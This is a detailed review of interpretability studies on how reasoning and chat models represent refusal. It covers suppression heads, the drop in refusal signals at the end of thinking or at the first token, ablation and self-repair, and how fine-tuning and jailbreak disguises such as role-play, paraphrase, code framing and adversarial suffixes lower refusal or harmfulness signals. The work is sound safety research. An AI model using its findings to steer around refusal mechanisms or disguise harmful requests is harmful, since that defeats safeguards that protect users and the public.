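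In all 18 models, the MLP blocks added more refusal evidence than the attention layers did. Most of what the MLP blocks added, a median of 64%, came from the last quarter of the network. Some layers also subtracted refusal evidence. The subtractions came to 0.32 times the additions for the MLP blocks and 1.20 times for the attention layers, so attention slightly reduced refusal evidence on balance. These were chat models that had been through safety training, so the result fits the existence of refusal suppression heads and is another reason not to assume that such heads occur only in models that fail.

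Weng and colleagues also measured how much refusal evidence the MLP blocks added at several points in the output of six Qwen reasoning models. The blocks added little a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the thinking. Their median contribution jumped to 16.76 just before the first token of the answer, close to where the cliff occurs, while attention showed no comparable rise. In a model that complies, the refusal could therefore be missing because the late MLP blocks didn't add it, even if no attention head lowered it.

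Attention and MLP blocks also work together. Weng and colleagues took the attention outputs from a run on a harmful request and patched them, at selected layers, into a run on a matched harmless request. With thinking switched off, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests before the patch and 58 after it. When the researchers also restored the original outputs of selected later MLP blocks, it refused 16.

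A stricter comparison restored either MLP or attention outputs at the same later layers, on requests that had played no part in choosing those layers:

| Model | Share of the shift removed by restoring MLP outputs | Share removed by restoring attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative share means that the shift grew. In these models, much of attention's contribution to refusal passes through later MLP blocks, and a single head's dot product doesn't include that part. The evidence is weaker for models that think before answering. With thinking switched on, the same patch raised Gemma's refusals of harmless requests only from 8 to 9.

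### Removing the heads

A high or low score is only a prediction of what would happen without the head, so Yin and colleagues tested it by ablation. They ranked the heads, set the contributions of the lowest-ranked ones to zero, and kept the size of the output stable so that the text would not fall apart. They tried cut-offs of 1%, 3% and 10%. The Llama model has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, so 3% of them would be about 31. (The abstract speaks of "3% of these heads", which could also mean a share of the suppressing heads alone, and so even fewer.)

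Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score at the last token on JailbreakBench. Ablating 3% reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Yin and colleagues did not generate text with 10% of the heads ablated, because removing that many can make a model's output collapse.

The refusal score was almost certain to rise, because the same probe was used to select the heads and to measure the effect of removing them. Deleting the terms with the most negative dot products with w raises w·h, unless later layers cancel the change. The same would happen with a probe for any other property, or with a probe whose weights were random.

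The attack success rate is much better evidence, because it depends on the text the model writes and is judged without the probe. But the rate can fall even if the model has not recovered its ability to refuse harmful requests. A damaged model that writes incoherent text also gives fewer harmful answers, as does a model that refuses everything. Yin and colleagues report the refusal score and the attack success rate for the ablated models, but neither measure distinguishes between these cases. They tested general knowledge and reasoning only in the retrained models.

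Damage is a serious possibility because of superposition, which Yin and colleagues raise themselves. A single activation mixes many directions that serve different tasks, so an intervention meant for refusal can disturb the others. Yin and colleagues write that some readers may remain unconvinced, "and rightly so".

The obvious control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If the attack success rate then stayed near 32%, general damage would be an unlikely explanation. Yin and colleagues don't report this control, and their appendices cover only the fitting of the probe and the retraining.

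Later studies have used such controls for related claims. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tested this on refusals of questions that a model can't answer, ablating either selected heads or random ones. In most cases, ablating the selected heads lowered the matching refusal signal more.

Random controls can also have large effects. Weng and colleagues found that restoring a random set of later MLP blocks in Gemma removed 73.5% of the shift towards refusal, compared with 82.3% for the blocks they had selected. The gap was wider in Qwen3-8B, at 30.4% against 65.4%. The result for Gemma is therefore much less specific to the selected blocks than the 82.3% figure alone would suggest.

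None of these later studies repeats the ablation on Yin and colleagues' reasoning models. Yang and colleagues worked with two of those models, but they place the main loss at the start of the thinking and cite the refusal cliff only as another form of safety collapse. The ablation results are good evidence that the lowest-ranked heads, as a group, help produce harmful answers. The results do not establish whether those heads act on refusal in particular, and whether they cause the fall at the end of the thinking.

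### Self-repair

Yin and colleagues also say that self-repair limits what ablation can show. When a researcher removes a component, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. Self-repair is then

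self-repair = actual change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the right token's score, and replacing its output with one from an unrelated text cuts that effect to about zero. If nothing else changed, the score would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, but it varied so much between tokens that it sometimes overshot, leaving the right token with a higher score than before.

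*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. One head contributed only +0.07 to the right name's lead over the wrong one. After the researchers removed the heads that normally supply the name, its contribution rose to +0.21. The contribution of a random head, used for comparison, stayed near zero.

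A model can also compensate for removed heads by suppressing a signal less. Some heads perform copy suppression, which means they lower the score of a word that earlier components already favour and that has appeared in the text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) took the small research model Pythia-410M and removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Backup heads contributed more with each removal. Copy suppression weakened because there was less of a signal to suppress, and it had almost vanished by the tenth removal.

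In the toy example, suppose that removing head A causes a later head to write (−0.8, 0.2), which contributes −1.8. The score then rises to 0 instead of 1.8, and the probability to 0.5 instead of 0.86. In Rushing and Nanda's terms, the change predicted from the direct effect is +2.8, the actual change is +1.0, and the self-repair is the difference, −1.8. The later head would not have appeared among the refusal suppression heads, because it did nothing until head A was removed.

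Self-repair therefore tends to make a head look less important under ablation than it is in the intact model. The attack success rate in Yin and colleagues' work fell despite any such compensation, so self-repair is not a reason to dismiss that result. But their list of heads may be incomplete, because a head whose removal changes nothing may still have been lowering the signal.

Some self-repair involves no other head or MLP block at all. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the vector's length. If ablation changes S to S′, the token's score changes by

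(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, a direct effect drops from 0.5 to 0, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the loss.

How often removing a head shortens the vector depends on the removal method. Rushing and Nanda tried three methods on one head in Pythia-160M, looking at the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The vector got shorter on all of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from another text. Zeroing a different head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it. Only the normalisation could have caused this. Yin and colleagues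 also zeroed their heads, although their rescaling step should limit such changes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues more generally that zero and average replacements change a component by different amounts, and that the choice can alter which components an experiment identifies. Repeating the refusal ablation with average outputs would show whether it picks out the same heads.

### Choosing training data by the size of the fall

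Ablation needs special software to run a model, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, so they also used the cliff to select data for ordinary retraining. For each candidate example they computed

misalignment score = I − I′

where I is the highest refusal score during the thinking and I′ is the score at the end. They then trained the model on the examples with the largest difference. They reasoned that a model that already represents the refusal needs only a few examples to start acting on it, and that the best examples are those where it loses the most.

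The candidates were about 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised harmful requests. The researchers compared their selection with keyword rules and with Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content. In each pair of figures below, the Llama model comes first and the Qwen model second. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Training data | Examples | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
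|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| Everything | about 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| Keyword rules | about 21,600 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% | 40.8%, 43.4% |
| Llama Guard | about 5,600 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
| Largest fall | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

Models trained on 700 examples, under 2% of the data, were nearly as safe as those trained on all of it and kept slightly more of their accuracy. The baseline rates depend on how one generates and judges the answers. Yang and colleagues measured 45% and 59% on JailbreakBench for the same two models before retraining. Yin and colleagues' own measurements still show a large drop.

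The comparison lacks a set of 700 random examples. At four examples per update, 700 examples take 175 updates, while the full set takes 10,000. Cao and colleagues removed a refusal from an ordinary chat model with 200 updates on everyday instructions, so a little training can weaken refusal a lot, and it may also be enough to restore it. If 700 random examples worked as well, selecting examples by the size of the fall would have contributed nothing, and the better accuracy might come from changing the model less.

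The retraining result also provides little evidence about the attention heads, because the selection uses only the probe's highest score during the thinking and its score at the end. The selection would work the same way if MLP blocks caused the entire drop in the score.

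## Do other studies of reasoning models find the loss at the same token?

Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score falls at the tokens that close the model's thinking, while Yang and colleagues placed the loss at the first token the model generates. Both teams studied DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model (R1-8B) and 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (R1-7B), so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

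### A drop at the first generated token

Yang and colleagues took their refusal directions from ordinary chat models of the same families. In each one, they looked for attention heads that influence whether the reply opens with "I", as in "I'm sorry", or with "Sure". They ablated these heads (200 in the two smaller chat models) on harmful requests and recorded how the activations changed at every layer. They then subtracted the change already present one layer earlier to get v, the direction of the heads' contribution at each layer.

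Steering with the directions also changes the reasoning models' behavior. Steering against them raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 45% to 75% for R1-8B and from 59% to 87% for R1-7B. Steering along them lowered it to 21% for R1-8B and 27% for R1-7B.

The refusal projection strength at token t is the average over all L layers:

Sₜ = (1/L) Σₗ (hₗ,ₜ · vₗ)

On harmful requests, the reasoning models stayed fairly close to their chat counterparts while processing the prompt. At the first generated token (t = 0), the chat models' projection stayed high and the reasoning models' dropped. Yang and colleagues call this *onset refusal collapse*. To measure it, they took the gap between the two models, G = S(chat) − S(reasoning), and computed how much it widened from the last prompt token to the first generated one:

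R = (G₀ − G₋₁) / (average size of the four projections involved)

They measured 100 harmful requests for each pair:

| Chat model | Reasoning model | Average R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-8B | 189% | 180% to 200% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-7B | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | R1-14B | 100% | 91% to 109% |

R can be positive even when the reasoning model loses nothing. For example, if the chat model's projection rises from 4 to 6 while the reasoning model's stays at 3, the gap widens from 1 to 3, the average size is 4, and R is 50%. The 7B pair is also poorly matched, because DeepSeek built R1-7B on a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics.

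To test whether the drop matters, Yang and colleagues added the refusal directions back at the first generated token only. A small network predicted the gap to the chat model, and this prediction set the strength of the addition. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 15.0% in R1-7B and from 37.4% to 7.4% in R1-8B. Forcing the thinking to start with the word "Safety" lowered the rate to 20.1% in R1-7B and 4.5% in R1-8B.

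These results show that a change at the first token can alter the answer hundreds of tokens later. They are weaker evidence that the drop caused the harmful answers, because adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything. Gemma, for example, refused a request about the benefits of yoga. Yang and colleagues don't report how the injection affected responses to harmless requests, or how adding a random direction of the same size would affect the model.

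They do report over-refusal for their proposed repair, SafeToken, which is one extra token appended after the prompt. They trained only its embedding, which is 4,096 numbers for R1-8B, on 1,000 examples. XSTest, in the last row, measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| | R1-8B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, StrongREJECT | 37.3% → 2.2% | 49.2% → 4.8% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 50.8% → 23.2% | 52.7% → 24.9% |
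| Over-refusal, XSTest | 5.2% → 11.6% | 13.2% → 37.2% |

Over-refusal more than doubled in both models. The token also worked less well against disguised requests. Yang and colleagues suggest that disguises interfere with an earlier step, the recognition of harm, where a token that restores refusal can't help.

A version of the token trained the same way but placed before the request did not lower the attack success rate at all. So position matters, but this experiment compared only the start and end of the prompt. It didn't test the end of the thinking, where Yin and colleagues found their drop.

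### What "Okay" does to the measurement

At t = 0, the chat model has typically just written "I", and the reasoning model has written "Okay" or "Alright". A projection partly reflects the token at the measured position, and these directions come from heads chosen for their effect on "I" versus "Sure". The gap could therefore widen because the chat model has started a refusal while the reasoning model has started reasoning, regardless of the reasoning model's final answer.

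Yang and colleagues' own data make this a serious possibility. The vast majority of the reasoning models' responses to harmful requests opened with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in refusal. They used the logit lens to compare requests that the model eventually refused with requests that it answered. In both groups, the affirmative words rose to the top in the deep layers while "I" and "Sorry" fell. They conclude that opening with such a word is a structural property of how these models start reasoning.

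R1-8B's projection also dropped at the first token when the request was harmless, while R1-7B's stayed fairly stable. The drop is therefore not specific to harmful requests in R1-8B, which has the largest collapse on them. It looks more specific in R1-7B, but that model has the smallest collapse.

The evidence doesn't include the projection itself, split by whether the model later refuses or answers the request. If the projection falls equally in both groups, the drop marks the start of reasoning and carries no information about the decision.

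Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) partly address this question with a different measurement in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They trained probes on the last layer's activation at the first thinking token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 across four reasoning models from different families. They evaluated harmful and harmless requests separately, so the probes could not have scored well just by telling the two apart. A classifier given only the first word did little better than chance, so the activation at a word like "Okay" carries information about the outcome, little of which is in the word itself.

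An experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues shows that that information can't settle every case. They asked R1-8B for instructions on identity theft and supplied the first sentence of its thinking. When the sentence began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model complied almost every time over 15 runs (an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1). When it began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused every time. The same sentences had nearly the same effect in R1-7B, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13.

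An activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token. The request and the word "Okay" are the same in both cases, so every activation at "Okay" is the same, as is any projection computed from it. Both outcomes were therefore still possible at that token, and which one occurred depended on the words after it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests whose outcome varied from run to run, so the argument doesn't cover requests that R1-8B always answers. The argument is also compatible with Ri and colleagues' result, because the first activation can predict which requests a model tends to refuse without determining the outcome of a borderline request.

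### The role of written reasoning

If the opening sentence can settle the outcome, the text must carry part of the refusal signal. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much by sampling five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. For R1-8B, the standard deviation of compliance scores was 0.21 across all answers to a request and 0.11 across answers that shared a chain of thought. Fixing the reasoning roughly halved the spread, so the step from reasoning to answer could also affect compliance. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the spread fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the reasoning almost entirely determined the score. The outcome also emerged more gradually in that model, while in R1-8B it was often settled after one sentence.

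Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the text from the activations. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-8B refused and steered the model towards compliance, using a difference-of-means direction from the template's last token. They varied what happened to the written reasoning:

| Steering | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
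| On | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| On | Removed | 70% |
| On | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Off | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

With the reasoning held fixed, a direction from the end of the thinking did about as well as the first one (43%). Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the reasoning text. The original reasoning protected the model better than it would have if refusal lay only in the activations. The text alone doesn't account for refusal either, because the reasoning from the steered run did not produce nearly as much compliance without steering as with it.

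The study covers one model, and the percentages come from the layers where steering worked best. It also has no condition that removes the reasoning without steering, so the removal could account for some of the 70%. Yin and colleagues' results make that less likely, since R1-8B and R1-7B refused more when the researchers cut the models' thinking short.

These two studies suggest that written reasoning reinforces whichever outcome it leans towards, since it protected the refusals in one set of requests and helped to undo them in the other. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect outside safety. Before a model had written any reasoning, its choice to call an external tool or not could sometimes be predicted from its activations. Steering flipped that choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning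 that followed often justified the new choice.

Ri and colleagues found that little changed once the reasoning was under way. They cut chains of thought at 20% of their length and made the model answer eight times from each cut. The answers varied only about as much as they would with a 95-to-5 split between refusing and complying. But a forced answer measures which response the model favors at that point, and the remaining 80% of the reasoning might still have changed it.

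### Heads that support refusal in lower layers

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a third location. They studied Qwen3 models, in which a user can switch the thinking off. All four sizes gave harmful answers more often with thinking on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 23.1% with thinking and 7.6% without.

With thinking off, the template still contains the tags that normally enclose the model's thinking, with only line breaks between them. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Yan and colleagues found that at this empty span, requests the model would refuse separated from requests it would answer. They then looked for attention heads that shift their strongest attention to the span when thinking is off. One head in layer 10 attended mostly to the word "assistant" in the template with thinking on and to the empty span with thinking off. The heads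 that did this most often were concentrated in the lower layers.

Ablating these heads lowered the refusal score more than ablating the same number of random heads in each layer. Yin and colleagues' ablation lacked this control, although the outcome measured here was a probe score, not the model's text.

Yin and colleagues' suppression heads sit mainly in deeper layers. Yan and colleagues' heads instead support refusal in a mode without reasoning, and their selection depends on where a head attends. Yin and colleagues select heads by probe score, which can miss early heads that act through later layers, so their method would probably overlook many of the heads that Yan and colleagues found. Both kinds of head could exist in one model.

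### Do the findings conflict?

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects a reading:

| | Score | Compared with | Where the signal is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | One frozen probe, last layer | Well-aligned reasoning models | End of thinking |
| Yang and colleagues | Directions from chat models, all layers | Chat models | First generated token |
| Ri and colleagues | Separation by outcome, measured afresh at each token | Refused against answered | Middle of thinking |
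| Yan and colleagues | Difference of means, each layer | Refused against answered | Throughout the thinking |

Ri and colleagues' curve looks hardest to reconcile with the others. The separation between runs that end in refusal and runs that end in compliance was high at the first token, fell during the thinking and recovered at the end. They found the same pattern in R1-8B, so in that model the separation peaks at the two places where the other teams found drops.

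But a level and a separation can move in opposite directions. Take these invented scores, with equal numbers of refused and answered requests:

| | Last prompt token | First generated token | Mid-thinking | End of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later refused | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Later answered | 2 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The average falls at the first token, as in Yang and colleagues' data. It then recovers and falls again at the end, as in Yin and colleagues' data. The difference between the groups follows the valley that Ri and colleagues found. All three findings could be true of the same model.

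In this example, the high score in mid-thinking doesn't indicate whether the model will refuse. Yan and colleagues found such a pattern in Qwen3-4B. During the thinking, harmful requests stayed distinguishable from harmless ones, but refused and answered requests overlapped. A study of medical models, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), likewise found signs of concern while the model read a harmful request, and signs of refusal mainly at the start of the answer. In the six cases where the model complied, the signs of concern appeared without the signs of refusal. These results favour reading Yin and colleagues' plateau as at least partly a harmfulness signal.

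The teams disagree about the cause. Restoring refusal at the first token cut R1-8B's harmful answers by four-fifths. It would have achieved little if the heads at the end of the thinking removed refusal whatever came before, so those heads probably respond to what the reasoning contains. In R1-8B, the single word "Safety" worked even better than the injected directions, which also suggests that the early intervention acts largely by changing what the model writes next.

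One experiment on R1-8B could decide the matter. Researchers would measure the average difference in activations between harmful requests the model refuses and those it answers, at several positions from the last prompt token to the end of the thinking. They would then add this difference to the activations in runs that end in compliance, one position at a time. In half the runs they would hold the written reasoning fixed, and in the other half let the model rewrite everything after the intervention. Harmless requests and random directions of the same size would serve as controls.

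If restoring the signal at the closing tokens produced refusals with the compliant reasoning unchanged, the late drop would itself be a cause of compliance. If restoring it worked only at the first token, and only when the model could rewrite its reasoning, the reasoning text would determine the outcome and the refusal cliff would only reflect it. If restoring it at the first token worked even with the reasoning fixed, later tokens would have to be getting the signal directly from that position through attention.

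## Does a model that complies still recognise the harm?

Yan and colleagues found that harmful requests stayed distinct from harmless ones throughout Qwen3-4B's thinking, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in ordinary chat models that comply because of further training, a disguised request or skipped layers. In most of these cases a probe can still read the harm, and the model fails to turn it into a refusal. Some disguises, however, make the request itself look harmless to the probe. (To "recognise" harm means here only that the activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones.)

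### Telling harmfulness from refusal

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction the same way, but at the request's last token. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so either direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

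Zhao and colleagues separated the two with requests that a model handles wrongly. They collected harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, none of them disguised. They then checked which group of correctly handled requests each activation resembled more:

| Request | At the request's last token | At the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
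| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations tend to group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model refuses at the end of the template tokens that follow it. When Zhao and colleagues deleted those template tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal partly forms there.

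Steering provides a second test. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the only answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer, while adding the refusal direction mostly did not. A more telling example in their slides is a request about making a bomb. The model answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No", which should not have happened if that direction represented harm.

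After Zhao and colleagues described this test on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal-like words more likely. The objection also applies to a drop in the refusal signal at the template's last token. The model is about to choose its first word there, so the drop may mean little more than that the reply will open differently.

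How distinct the harmfulness and refusal directions are varies by model and layer. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B they are closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across categories of harm than the refusal direction does.

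A model doesn't need safety training to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) studied 12 small models, including models without chat training, ordinary chat models and models whose refusals had been removed. Harmful intent was linearly separable in all three kinds, with an average AUROC of 0.982. This makes it less surprising that a model can still recognise harm after it stops refusing. But this "recognition" may amount to little, since a model that has only learned to predict text could separate many harmful requests by their topic.

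### Models that lost refusals through further training

Cao and colleagues carried out the largest test of whether recognition survives. They took eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and trained 138 new versions on ordinary data. Three of the five datasets contained general or programming instructions, one maths problems and one medical exam questions. For most versions they trained only a small set of added weights, but for 18 they retrained the whole model.

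The researchers counted a version as refusing less if its rate of harmful answers rose by at least 10 percentage points. That happened in 84 of the 138 versions, and all but three of those 84 had been trained on the instruction datasets. The researchers fitted probes on the original models and applied them to every new version without retraining them.

At the request's last token, the AUROC never fell below 0.9987, and the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the probe's direction stayed at 0.97 to 1.13 times its original size. This held even for a Ministral-8B version that gave harmful answers to 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation persisted even though, in the versions that refused less, the activations at this token shifted by a median of about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request.

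At the template's last token, versions whose harmful answers had increased more kept less separation. The median separation kept was 0.38 for the versions that refused less and 0.87 for the others. The rank correlation between the increase in harmful answers and the separation kept was −0.87 over all 138 versions and between −0.69 and −0.93 within single models. At the request's last token, there was almost no correlation (0.16).

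The drop in separation follows the change in refusals more closely than it follows the training data. Training on maths problems normally left refusals in place, but in OLMo-2-13B it raised the rate of harmful answers by 23 to 35 points. Those three versions kept only 0.20 to 0.23 of the separation, the lowest of any that changed only the added weights. Cao and colleagues trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds. For four combinations of model and dataset, only some of the runs crossed the 10-point line, and those runs always kept less separation than the others.

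### Which requests get through

The pattern also holds for individual requests. On Cao and colleagues' scale, the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful request scores 1. At the template's last token, the bank robbery request scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B, 0.52 in the version that gave a plan and 1.01 in the version that still refused. In the latter two, the probe at the request's last token still classified the request as harmful.

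Across the versions that refused less, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95. The original model's scores hardly predicted which requests the new version would answer (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68, depending on the model), so the answered requests were mostly not borderline cases to begin with. The new version's own scores were much better predictors (0.70 to 0.96).

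No single cut-off separates answers from refusals, though. The model gave a harmful answer to the bank robbery request at 0.52 but still declined the request about antibiotic-resistant bacteria at 0.30.

### How far the result can be trusted

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other probes and other requests. Each figure below is the median share of the original separation that remained:

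| Measurement | Request: still refusing | Request: refusing less | Template: still refusing | Template: refusing less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Refitted linear probe | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Similarly worded pairs (XSTest) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
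| Control: probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the template's last token, the harmfulness probe's performance drops less than the length control's where refusals survived training, but more where refusals weakened. General disturbance from training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

On requests from other sources, the versions that refused less kept only 0.84 of the separation at the request's last token, which weakens the claim that recognition is fully intact. The threshold also transferred badly. Even in the original models, the probe at that token flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources. The probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of them, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. The probe at the request's last token flagged at most 6% of that set. This difference fits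 Zhao and colleagues' account, since models tend to refuse such harmless requests by mistake.

On the similarly worded pairs, the loss at the template's last token was much smaller. Among the Qwen3 versions with added weights, those that refused less kept 0.94 to 1.01 of the separation on these pairs, about the same as those that still refused. The size of the drop therefore depends on the kind of request, and a figure like 0.38 isn't a general measure of how much signal a model has lost.

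Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token, and their checks during training show why causation is hard to establish by observation. In the runs that ended with fewer refusals, the separation at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, harmful answers had increased by 9 points out of an eventual 22. The separation would be expected to fall first if it caused the change in answers, but this order could also appear without a causal link. A model's first word changes only when another word becomes more likely, so a steady internal shift can be well under way before the text changes. To test for a cause, researchers would have to restore the original activations at the template's last token and see whether the refusals came back.

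Other evidence suggests that training damages refusal while leaving recognition in place. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed when they deliberately trained models to accept harmful instructions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that two safety-trained versions of a Llama 3 model gave no harmful answers at first, but had attack success rates of 59.6% and 85.7% after training on only 100 harmless examples. Two other abilities the models had learned in training declined much less. The paper takes this as a sign that the link between recognition and output is fragile, although the difference in decline doesn't by itself show where the damage is.

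The evidence for reasoning models is more limited. Cao and colleagues gave DeepSeek's R1-8B the same training, and the separation at the request's last token stayed at 1.01 to 1.04 times its original size. At the template's last token, where this model starts its thinking, the separation fell to between 0.60 and 0.70 times its original size after training on the instruction datasets. But the model also nearly stopped writing out its reasoning, so its harmful answers before and after training aren't comparable.

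### Requests that hide the harm

Unlike further training, a jailbreak changes only the prompt. Arditi and colleagues examined one kind of jailbreak in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. It is a string of characters, found by automated search, that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. With this suffix, the refusal signal at the template's last token fell to about the level seen for harmless requests. With a random suffix of the same length, the signal stayed high.

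Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When an adversarial suffix was added, they attended mostly to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. The refusal signal was low because these heads no longer carried over the relevant information. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Their own analysis covers a single suffix in a single model.

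Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks generally leave a model's recognition of harm intact. Zhao and colleagues found that the jailbreak prompts they tested lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce how harmful a model perceives the prompt to be.

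Both can be right, because different attacks affect different signals. Chua and colleagues measured refusal and harmfulness signals during three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Telling the model to play an unrestricted character lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Paraphrasing the request left the refusal signal high but lowered the harmfulness signal below that of ordinary harmless requests. Presenting the request as a programming task lowered both signals, making them much like those of a harmless prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the programming attack had the same effect, but the other two left both signals moderate to high.

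Llama complied with the paraphrased requests even though its refusal signal was active. This is hard to explain if the refusal signal determines the answer. Either something else outweighed the signal, or the direction wasn't measuring a tendency to refuse in these prompts.

A low harmfulness reading on a disguised prompt is also weak evidence that the model failed to recognise the harm. Chua and colleagues computed their directions from 300 short, blunt requests in AdvBench and 300 ordinary conversations in UltraChat, and a long prompt full of code resembles neither. Cao and colleagues' probe at the request's last token often missed even undisguised harmful requests from new sources. Asking the model Zhao and colleagues' question, whether the disguised request could cause harm, could provide an independent check.

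Even so, the harmfulness signal can be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues classified each request by whether the activation at its last token was closer to those of harmful requests or harmless ones. In Qwen2, this caught 75% of the harmful requests that persuasive rewriting had got the model to accept, while the dedicated classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. In the requests this method missed, the persuasive rewriting may also have hidden the harm.

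### Harm that becomes readable during the answer

Chua and colleagues also looked for harmfulness after the model had started to write. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply and computed two new directions:

harmfulness in the reply = average over harmful replies − average over harmless replies

refusal in the reply = average over refusals − average over harmful replies

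Ablating the refusal direction made the model comply, which produced harmful replies to the same requests. Comparing a refusal with a harmful reply to the same request holds the topic constant, so the second direction should be less affected by subject matter.

In both models, the role-play and paraphrase attacks produced high harmfulness readings during the reply, similar to those for plain harmful requests. This was true even of the paraphrases whose prompts had given harmless-looking readings in Llama. The programming disguise produced weaker readings, but these were still distinguishable from those for harmless replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it.

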